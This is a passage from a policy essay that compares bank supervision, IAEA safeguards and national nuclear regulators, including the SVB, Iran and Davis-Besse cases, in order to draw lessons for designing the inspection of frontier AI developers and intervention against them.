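Under the 90-day limit, the main supervisor keeps some discretion but can no longer forbear on its own. It can choose a different course only if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees, and it must renew that decision every 90 days. After about nine months, the grounds for keeping the bank open become very narrow.

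### How the rule performed in the financial crisis

GAO counted 569 banks that fell into one of the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the problem list at the end of the period, and 46 had been dissolved at little or no cost to the fund. Only 30 were open and neither undercapitalised nor on the problem list.

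Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. The median loss to the fund was 29.1% of assets for those banks and 27.7% for the 270 that triggered it. After GAO adjusted for differences in the banks' condition, losses were one to three percentage points lower under the rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that raised capital early to avoid the thresholds. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often did this.

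Capital is a late signal because a loss reduces it only when the bank records the loss, which happens after borrowers start missing payments. In early 2007, bad loans made up 1.29% of assets at the banks that would later fail and 0.64% at their healthy peers. A year later the figures were 4.54% and 1.25%, and most of the failures were still to come. Once capital fell, it fell fast. 40% of the failed banks that triggered the rule skipped its first stage, and nearly half of them failed after two quarters or less below the capital threshold.

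Supervisors usually knew a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received their first enforcement action in their last 180 days, not counting actions under the rule. That share fell to about 22% among later failures. Supervisors who could both inspect and intervene were good at detecting trouble but slow to act on it, although their watch lists also included banks that survived.

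GAO recommended that regulators consider extra triggers, and 26 of 28 experts it surveyed thought one based on the quality of a bank's loans would help. But an earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks, and it has to rest on something regulators can measure. In the 1990s, regulators tried to build the concentration of a bank's lending into the capital rules and gave up because they couldn't find a reliable measure.

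### The European split

Another remedy for slow supervisors is to give the final decision to a different body. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks and can order them to raise capital, drop risky business or replace managers. But when a bank is collapsing, the ECB's role is to declare it "failing or likely to fail". The Single Resolution Board (SRB), a separate EU agency, then considers whether a private rescue could still work and whether an EU-run resolution (an orderly rescue or break-up) is in the public interest. If it decides on resolution, it writes a scheme setting out who bears the losses and what happens to the business.

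The scheme goes to the European Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. In the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, to object that the resolution is not in the public interest, or to approve or reject a large change in the money drawn from the common resolution fund. National authorities then carry out the scheme. If the SRB warns the ECB that a bank is failing and the ECB makes no declaration within three days, the SRB can make the finding itself, a backup power rather like the FDIC's.

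This chain worked quickly for Banco Popular, one of Spain's larger banks. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared that the bank was failing, because depositors were withdrawing their money and it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The SRB adopted a scheme overnight and the Commission endorsed it early the next morning. Shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds lost everything, Santander bought the bank for one euro, and the branches opened as usual. Popular had still reported capital above its required minimum that spring, so a rule based on capital alone would have missed the failure. The SRB could act this fast largely because it had already hired a valuer and approached possible buyers.

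Later the same month the ECB declared two banks in the Veneto region of Italy failing, as it had done with Popular. But this time the SRB decided that resolution was not in the public interest, and Italy wound the banks up under its own law with about €4.8 billion in public cash as well as guarantees.

Dividing a decision makes it harder to know whom to sue. In 2022 the EU's General Court accepted that investors in Popular could challenge the SRB's scheme, but rejected their arguments. The Commission appealed, and in June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-551/22 P that the scheme could not be challenged on its own, because it had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. EU law does not allow an agency to exercise such wide policy discretion without an EU institution taking responsibility. The Court had already ruled in 2021, in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV, that the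 ECB's declaration was only a preparatory step. An investor therefore has to sue the Commission, and can challenge the SRB's reasoning in that lawsuit.

The ruling gives the investors one clear defendant, the Commission, but the Commission had the least time to review the file. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has the formal authority, while the SRB probably has most of the real authority.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the missing order

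The European split does not prevent a supervisor from being slow to escalate. An American example of slow escalation is Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised together with California's financial regulator. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and California closed the bank the next day. Prompt corrective action had played no part, because SVB was well capitalised by its reported ratios, which left out large losses on its bonds, as the rules allowed.

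In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was and had not done enough about the vulnerabilities they found. The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Twelve were matters requiring immediate attention (MRIAs). Six findings, all from November 2021, concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals.

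The number of findings is a poor guide to how well the supervisors understood the danger. About half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers. Only one dealt directly with interest-rate risk, the source of the bond losses, and the supervisors issued it less than four months before the failure. They had rated the bank's liquidity "strong" until 2021.

Even so, they knew enough to act sooner. In autumn 2021 a new team considered rating SVB's governance deficient. Staff at the San Francisco bank and at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington decided that they lacked the support for that rating, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. This is close to the reluctance that Boot and Thakor predicted, although here one team was protecting another's judgement. The downgrade came in August 2022 and created a presumption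 that the supervisors would take informal enforcement action. They began to draft a memorandum of understanding, which had to pass through several offices at the Federal Reserve and the Californian regulator. It was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the downgrade.

Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No formal policy required this. In 2021 staff warned SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The reviewers found it difficult to judge how much the pressure to hold back had mattered. Resources were also short. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

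### Two examiners for the same bank

A single failure can't show whether some supervisors are generally softer than others. Comparing ratings across banks doesn't settle it either, because banks can choose their regulator by choosing their charter, and weak banks may seek out lenient regulators. Agarwal and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks, many of which have alternated between federal and state examinations since the mid-1990s, every 12 or 18 months depending on their size. The schedule does not depend on how the bank is doing, so any consistent difference between federal and state ratings should come from the examiners.

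A study of examinations from 1996 to 2010 found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners reversed some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and higher capital ratios under federal examiners, which suggests that tougher examiners changed banks' behaviour as well as their ratings.

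State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of the difference than any other factor Agarwal and colleagues considered. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks. States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure and costlier closures, but this finding is a correlation, and other differences between states may contribute.

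The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the study provides little evidence about how examiners treat banks that are already in serious trouble. Two of its four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks when the CSBS (2012), the association of state supervisors, sent them its comments on an early version, and the Federal Reserve was one of the agencies the study compared.

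Federal and state supervisors both inspect and intervene, so the study does not compare a combined design with a referral design. It is better evidence for having a second inspector. Before Congress introduced the rotation, both supervisors took part in every examination. Afterwards they took turns, and supervision became more lenient overall. A tough second examiner seems to do more good by taking part in the same examination than by conducting the next one a year later.

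### A higher bar for escalation

American regulators have since made it harder for examiners to escalate. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's heads of supervision told staff to issue an MRA on safety grounds only for a deficiency that has significantly harmed a bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" (Guynn and Williams, 2026, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*). Enforcement for an unsafe practice requires abnormal harm or an abnormal probability of it, with abnormal meaning substantially more than significant. If a bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners should normally make only a non-binding observation. The statement replaced one from October 2025, and the Federal Reserve issued a further version in September 2026.

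The OCC and the FDIC went further and put their standards into a binding rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) explains that an imprudent practice now counts as unsafe only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, or is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. The test for an MRA is looser. Examiners can issue one if they could reasonably expect such harm, or for an actual violation of banking law.

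Critics objected that it is often too late to prevent harm once it is likely, and that the standard would rule out action on improbable but very damaging events. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC replied that "likely" struck the right balance between probability, clarity and simplicity, and they declined to attach a percentage to it. On the reasoning in the previous section, the critics have a point, because the chance of danger that justifies action should fall as the possible harm grows. A fixed standard of likelihood does not allow for that, although the reference to the insurance fund may leave some room for it.

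The OCC and the FDIC cite SVB's failure as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks, and the many technology findings support their argument. But the Federal Reserve's reviewers had linked the slow response to a heavier burden of proof, which the new standards formalize. It is too early to know whether the narrower focus or the heavier burden will have the larger effect.

### Supervising AI developers like banks

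In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for giving supervisors of AI developers the powers to both inspect and intervene, in a design modelled partly on bank supervision. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published the proposal as Wills's own view. The law would bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview employees, observe meetings and ask for more information whenever something worried them. They could start with informal advice and, if they found serious risks, delay a model's deployment, require changes to it or revoke the developer's licence.

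The case for discretion is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, and that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors could build up knowledge now and wait for evidence before imposing burdensome requirements. They would also learn about models that developers use only internally. Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer too much to the industry, act arbitrarily or become a target for hackers. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion.

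The record of bank supervision supports the first half of this proposal better than the second. Wide access let supervisors detect trouble early, at least in the financial crisis, but when they had discretion over whether to act, they often waited. Congress tried to correct this with triggers based on banks' capital ratios, and AI has no comparable measure.

A capital ratio means the same thing at every bank, and falsifying the accounts behind it is a crime. Analysts can also test it against hundreds of past bank failures, which is how GAO showed that it is a lagging indicator. The candidate measures for AI have none of these advantages. Computing power is easy to measure, and Wills uses it to decide which developers to supervise, but it indicates a model's scale, not whether the model is dangerous. OpenAI's "Critical" rating is defined on OpenAI's own scale, and a refusal rate depends on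 which prompts the tester picks. There has also been no series of AI disasters that could be used to set a threshold.

Capital also protects depositors against losses from any source, whether bad mortgages or fraud. An AI safeguard usually addresses one kind of risk, so a supervisor can't infer from a working malware filter whether the same model would help someone make a weapon. An AI trigger rule would probably need several thresholds, each with its own test.

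Finding qualified supervisors may be just as hard. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and at that rate five AI developers would need only 75 to 100 supervisors. But the methods for judging a frontier model are still in dispute, while bank examiners can learn from manuals and decades of practice. The people who know the AI methods best can also earn far more at the companies. The results on state examiners suggest that a shortage of skill leads to leniency as well as missed problems.

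Wills suggests that governments could attract experts by offering them public service and real decision-making power. This favors combining inspection and intervention, since an agency that can only refer findings has less power to offer. But AISI has recruited capable evaluators without any power to give orders, so the advantage may be modest. A shortage of experts is a more serious problem for backup inspection, because the second agency would hire from the same small group.

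Bank law has one kind of trigger that requires neither a capital ratio nor many experts. The FDIC's 60-day limit runs from a written recommendation, so it depends on someone making a finding. An AI law could set a similar deadline for whoever holds the intervention power to act on a serious finding or justify a refusal to a second authority. SVB's supervisors had a presumption in favour of enforcement but no statutory deadline for finishing the memorandum.

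## Inspection and referral in nuclear oversight

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects sovereign states, and nobody can enforce an order against a state the way courts and police can enforce a bank supervisor's order. Its member governments gave it broad rights to inspect and few to intervene, and left enforcement to the United Nations Security Council. This is the referral design people most often propose copying for AI. National nuclear regulators can usually both inspect and intervene.

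### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all its members except the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France from having nuclear weapons. The other members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept "safeguards", which are checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to check for uranium particles.

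Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute governs what follows when they find a breach. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the agency's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, and Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, divides the process into five steps:

1. The inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General sends the report to the Board of Governors.
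3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred.
4. The Board calls on the state to correct it.
5. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The process becomes political at the third step. The Board consists of 35 governments, some chosen for their advanced nuclear technology and the rest elected by region. It decides most questions by simple majority. The Security Council can then demand changes, impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto a resolution.

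The agency itself can do very little to a state that refuses to comply. The Board may suspend technical assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material that the agency or its members supplied. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, may suspend a persistent violator's membership privileges. The agency cannot close a plant, seize uranium or force its way in. The Statute provides for access "at all times to all places and data", but *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (Goldschmidt, 2011) points out that the agreements states actually sign give inspectors much less.

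In theory the process is automatic, because the Statute uses the word "shall" at each step from the inspectors to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* contrasts this with the politics of applying the Statute. The Board must report any non-compliance it finds, but it can decline to make the finding, and the Statute sets no deadline for the report.

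The Board has used both kinds of discretion. In 2004 and 2005 the Director General told it that South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. Goldschmidt considers both clear cases of non-compliance, but the Board made no finding against either country. After Libya confessed to a weapons programme and agreed to give it up, the Board found it in non-compliance in 2004 and reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Director General issued a damning report on Iran in November 2003, but the Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance and until February 2006 to refer the case to the Security Council, largely because Iran had promised France, Germany and Britain that it would suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections.

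Some of this discretion was sensible, because Libya's cooperation deserved a different response from Iran's concealment. But Iran could later point to the lenient treatment of other states and argue that its own referral had no legal basis. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six findings of non-compliance in the agency's history, so any general lesson rests on a few very different countries.

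### Iran from June 2025 to late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, as UN Geneva (2025) reported. The resolution, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), mostly concerned old activities. Inspectors had detected man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, had concluded that three of these sites belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had given no credible explanation of where the material went. The Board put off its report to the Security Council and expressed support for the ongoing talks between the United States and Iran.

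Israel attacked Iran the day after the resolution, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The evidence that the resolution led to the strikes is weak. People were already talking about an imminent Israeli attack before the vote, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The resolution may have made the attack easier to defend diplomatically. But Grossi said a few days after Israel's attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, so the attackers were not simply enforcing the agency's findings.

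Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the remaining inspectors left in early July. Some access returned in the autumn. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a process for inspecting the bombed sites, and in November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025).

Meanwhile France, Germany and Britain had brought back the UN sanctions that the Security Council lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal. Kitsell (2025), Britain's ambassador to the agency, told the Board that six earlier Security Council resolutions were in force again. In November the Board adopted a resolution pressing Iran for information about its enriched uranium. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran responded by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February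 2026.

The Board postponed its report in June, September and November 2025 and again in March and June 2026, according to a joint statement by the four Western powers behind the resolutions (UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). The four powers acknowledged that the report was a legal duty and said the Board had deferred it to give Iran time to change course. In June 2026 the Board noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared material for a year, but said only that it stood ready to take further action (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, almost 15 months after the finding.

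Even then, the referral had little immediate effect. Russia and China, which can each veto Security Council action, voted against it, so the Arms Control Association judged action unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The Council's sanctions committee was also not functioning (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and Russia and China opposed reviving it (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

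By November 2026 inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites. The agency last estimated Iran's most worrying stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, meaning that 60% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its rough measure of the amount needed for a bomb, so the stock, which contains about 265 kilograms, is enough for about ten if Iran enriches it further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the Israeli strikes began.

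The four Western powers accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again. According to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026), Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors does not depend on whether the attacks were lawful, but the threat of another attack is an obvious reason for its reluctance to reveal where its uranium is.

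### When others act on the findings, or alongside them

Nuclear accounting depends on an unbroken record. An inspector who sealed a container last month can check the seal, but one who has been away for a year may have to measure everything again and investigate what happened in between. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports the Western powers' complaint that the agency had lost this "continuity of knowledge" for a year and a half. The strikes on Iran's enrichment plants badly damaged them, but also left the world less certain about the uranium the plants had already produced.

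Military action also makes inspection riskier for the inspected state. A record of where material is stored, which reassures other governments in peacetime, helps them choose targets in wartime. In November 2026 Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep the information it holds confidential. The Statute forbids staff to disclose secrets they learn on duty, but a government that fears an attack may not want to rely on that rule.

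Iraq had a stronger basis for similar suspicions in the 1990s, when American intelligence used the UN's special inspection commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. After the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

Outside force has sometimes helped inspectors, though. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq exceptional powers, and they uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that routine IAEA inspections had missed. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 because it feared an American invasion. By March 2003 the inspectors had found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed, but the invasion went ahead.

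These cases suggest that a threat improves access only while the inspected state believes cooperating will prevent the threatened action. Iran now has little reason to believe this. The same problem could arise with an AI developer, though the stakes would be much lower. If a government might ban a model whatever the inspectors conclude, the developer gains less by being open with them.

A referral design is supposed to protect inspectors by leaving enforcement to another body, but this protection is weak if powerful members don't wait for the referral. The United States sat on the Board, voted for the June 2025 resolution and bombed Iran ten days later. The Board had not yet sent its finding to the Security Council, and the Council had not authorised an attack. Iran must have seen the separation between inspection and punishment as a formality.

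The Board's caution did not preserve the inspections either. It deferred its report for more than a year, and Iran's cooperation got worse. The deferral coincided with two wars and the return of sanctions, so it was not a fair test of patience, although the Western powers treat it as proof that patience failed. An earlier referral would probably have met the same vetoes.

### Should a finding have automatic consequences?

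Goldschmidt's answer to such delays is a trigger rule, like the capital thresholds for American banks. Goldschmidt (2006), in *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, proposed that the Security Council adopt one binding resolution in advance, covering any state that the IAEA later finds in non-compliance. The finding would have three consequences:

- Inspectors would get much wider access, until they could conclude that the state's declarations were correct and complete.
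- Within 60 days, the state would have to accept a second kind of safeguards agreement, which stays in force even if the state leaves the NPT.
- The state would have to suspend enrichment and other sensitive fuel work for ten years, and the Council could extend the suspension.

None of these measures involves economic sanctions or force. The second is a response to North Korea, which the Board first found in non-compliance in 1993. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. By 2009 Goldschmidt had softened the third measure so that it would apply only if the state failed to cooperate fully.

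He argues for settling the rule in advance because governments would not yet know which of their friends it might hurt. He also thinks inspection works better than enforcement. In 2011 he described the international response to non-compliance as the weakest part of the system and said that more money and staff would not have changed what the agency did in Iran or North Korea.

Christopher Ford, a former American official who attended Board meetings on Iran from 2003, supports a modest automatic rule but doubts a wider one. *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (Ford, 2009) argues that if penalties followed automatically from a finding, governments would fight over the finding instead, and the Board would have to make decisions that the UN Charter assigns to the Council. Ford thinks the dispute over Iran had already damaged the Board as a technical body. Russia and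 China would also have to give up their chance to veto action in each case, and he sees no reason why they would.

Ford is more worried about harsher versions. Bennett Ramberg, another former official, had proposed a timetable for states that failed to "cure" a violation, starting with a demand to comply and reaching military action in the ninth week. Ford objects that a state could cheat in secret, open up only the site that inspectors had discovered, and count as cured, escaping the penalty without having to give up the ambition behind the violation.

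Goldschmidt wanted the Board to treat any special report on a country as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. He acknowledged that some governments might fear the agency's staff would then bury serious breaches in their annual summary to avoid setting off a crisis. He thought this unlikely, because a cover-up would ruin the agency's credibility if discovered, and because the Board could soften the consequences, as it did for Libya. The second reason holds only if the consequences are not fully automatic. A softer rule makes inspectors less afraid to report a breach, but it also gives states less reason to fear being caught.

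The return of sanctions on Iran in 2025 was a partial test of this idea. Under the 2015 deal, a participant could complain of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the sanctions. Ford had pointed out that automatic rules reverse the veto in this way. Russia and China agreed to such a rule for one country as part of a larger bargain, so his doubt about their consent was too strong, at least for limited rules. The rule restored the sanctions in law, but both countries rejected them as unlawful and obstructed the committee meant to monitor them, withholding the cooperation needed to carry them out.

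Also, a complaint by governments set off the sanctions, whereas Goldschmidt's rule would have started from the Board's finding. It is hard to say whether the Board would have made that finding in June 2025 if a ten-year ban on enrichment might have followed. Eleven members abstained even though the resolution had no immediate consequence.

### A shutdown order that stayed in draft

National reactor regulators don't need a foreign government's consent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at each power plant and can order a reactor to shut down, immediately if necessary. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Some countries have given their inspectors less freedom. Goldschmidt recalls that in 2007, almost four years before the Fukushima accident, IAEA reviewers advised Japan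 to let its inspectors enter plants at any time.

At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC had the power both to inspect and to intervene, but it hesitated to intervene. In 2001, engineers at another American plant had found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a tube broke off, the reactor could lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could wait. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop in the spring.

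NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down by 31 December, but senior managers did not issue it. They accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February 2002 with some extra precautions. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt.

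The draft order addressed cracks, and the NRC did not know about the hole. Acid had been corroding the metal for years, so shutting down seven weeks earlier would have reduced the danger only slightly. The Davis-Besse case therefore involved a failure of inspection as well as a hesitation to intervene.

Later inquiries criticised both. The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the agency, the company and the industry had failed to learn from earlier leaks elsewhere. That December, the NRC's Inspector General found that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision to let the plant run. He said the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law allowed it to act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this account and defended the decision as a judgement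 about safety. GAO reported in 2004 that inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion without recognising what they meant, and that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown.

In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001, and it agreed to pay $28 million. The deception made inspection harder because even inspectors with offices inside the plant depended partly on what the company told them.

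In terms of the earlier calculation, the Inspector General accused the NRC of setting its threshold for action too high. A separate decision-maker who cared less about the company's losses might have helped, but would have received the same incomplete file about cracks. A written standard for shutdown or a duty to explain publicly why the managers had set the draft order aside would have addressed the problem more directly.

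### France merges its experts with its regulator

France's division of labour routinely produced such public explanations. From 2006 its nuclear safety authority, ASN, was an independent regulator with about 500 staff that inspected plants and could order them to close. A separate institute, IRSN, had about 1,700 staff and did most of the technical assessment. It studied operators' safety cases, carried out research and published its advice to ASN, which made the decisions. France therefore separated technical assessment from decision-making but kept inspection and intervention together in ASN.

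ASN could still act firmly under this arrangement. In 2017 it made EDF, the state-controlled operator, shut down all four reactors at Tricastin until the company strengthened an embankment that an earthquake might have breached.

In February 2023 the government proposed merging the two bodies. It was planning at least six new reactors and wanted to run old ones for longer, and it argued that a single organisation would handle cases faster and make better use of scarce experts. Supporters also pointed to the NRC, which has its own technical staff. IRSN's unions and many of its scientists objected that experts inside the regulator might shape their advice to suit its management, and that a reorganisation would slow the work down just as the workload grew. Because the advice was published separately, outsiders had been able to see when the regulator departed from it, and critics feared losing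 that. France's national audit court had advised against a merger in 2014.

The National Assembly rejected the plan in March 2023, but parliament passed a revised version in 2024. The merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025. The law requires it to keep expert assessment separate from decision-making and to publish the results of its experts' work, so part of the old separation survives as an internal rule.

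The early results are weak evidence about which side was right. In July 2025 ASNR set the conditions under which EDF could run its 20 reactors of the 1,300-megawatt class beyond 40 years. The merger had evidently not halted large decisions, but ASN and IRSN had done most of the preparation beforehand. A better test would compare how long similar files take before and after the merger, and how often the authority overrules its experts, but collecting enough cases will take several years. A loss of independence would be harder to detect than a delay, because an expert who softens advice before writing it down leaves no published disagreement.

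The French system is a useful model for AI because IRSN had influence without any power to give orders. ASN could ignore its advice, but had to do so publicly. A government could easily copy this by requiring whoever has the power to intervene to publish the evaluators' advice alongside the decision.

### Counting uranium and copying weights

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" borrow from a system built around a physical substance. Uranium exists in limited amounts, and enriching it takes large plants. Inspectors can add what a country received to what it started with, subtract what it used and shipped out, and compare the result with the actual stock, where any theft leaves a shortfall.

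Unlike uranium, model weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original untouched, so an inspector who finds the file in its place learns nothing about other copies. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes in common formats and fits on a portable drive. Uranium also leaves traces, and inspectors found particles in Iran years after the work had ended, even though Iran had tried to clean the sites. Someone who deletes a model may leave some computer logs behind, but logs are easier to destroy or fake than uranium traces.

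The advanced chips that train and run large models are easier to count, since they are physical objects from a small number of manufacturers. An inspectorate could register them and check that they were still in the declared data centres. It would then know roughly how much computing power a developer had, but it would need access to the machines or their records to learn what the developer was using them for. Counting chips would also be little help with a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

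A state that breaks its safeguards agreement usually controls the nuclear programme itself, whereas private companies build most frontier AI models, and their home governments can give them orders. This should make enforcement easier within a country, but it may be harder between countries because most leading developers are in the United States and China. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, and the IAEA has never had to refer a permanent member to the Council.

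### Who would act on an AI inspectorate's findings?

In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed the most ambitious model of nuclear oversight, an international authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no state could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, in part because it would have lost its veto while the United States kept its bombs until the system was running. Governments were instead willing to accept the IAEA, which was founded in 1957.

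Three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The international body they described would go beyond the IAEA's powers by combining inspection with intervention. It would inspect systems above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how widely developers could deploy those systems. The three leaders did not explain what would happen if a government told its own company to ignore a restriction.

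The same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed instead that an international organisation examine countries' AI regulation and certify those that met its standards, while national regulators supervised the companies. Participating states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries chips. The power to act against a company would therefore lie with its national regulator, and the power to act against a country with its trading partners. This arrangement needs no Security Council vote, but a trade ban against the United States or China would be very costly for the states that imposed it.

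Britain's plan is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is used for good purposes and kept from bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Britain is offering its expertise to companies and other countries.

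The compact so far includes inspection, but the announcement names no body that would "step in" and no consequence if the independent experts reach an alarming conclusion. The G20 could not easily fill this gap, since it has no inspectors and its agreements are not legally binding. It does include the United States and China, whose support is necessary according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026).

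For now, the power to act would stay with national governments. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. As a result, if the compact produced a finding against a developer in Britain next year, AISI would still have no power to issue an order. The G20 could reduce this problem without creating a new enforcer by having each member name a national authority with the power to restrict a model and give that authority a deadline like the FDIC's 60 days. The IAEA's Board had no deadline, and it deferred a mandatory report for almost 15 months.

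## How emergency powers are declared, used and ended

Emergency powers let someone act within days or hours, unlike the IAEA's referral process, but the holder may use them when there is no real emergency or keep them after an emergency has passed. The rules for any such power must specify who declares the emergency, who acts, what they may do, when the power lapses and who reviews its use.

### Declaring an emergency and acting on it

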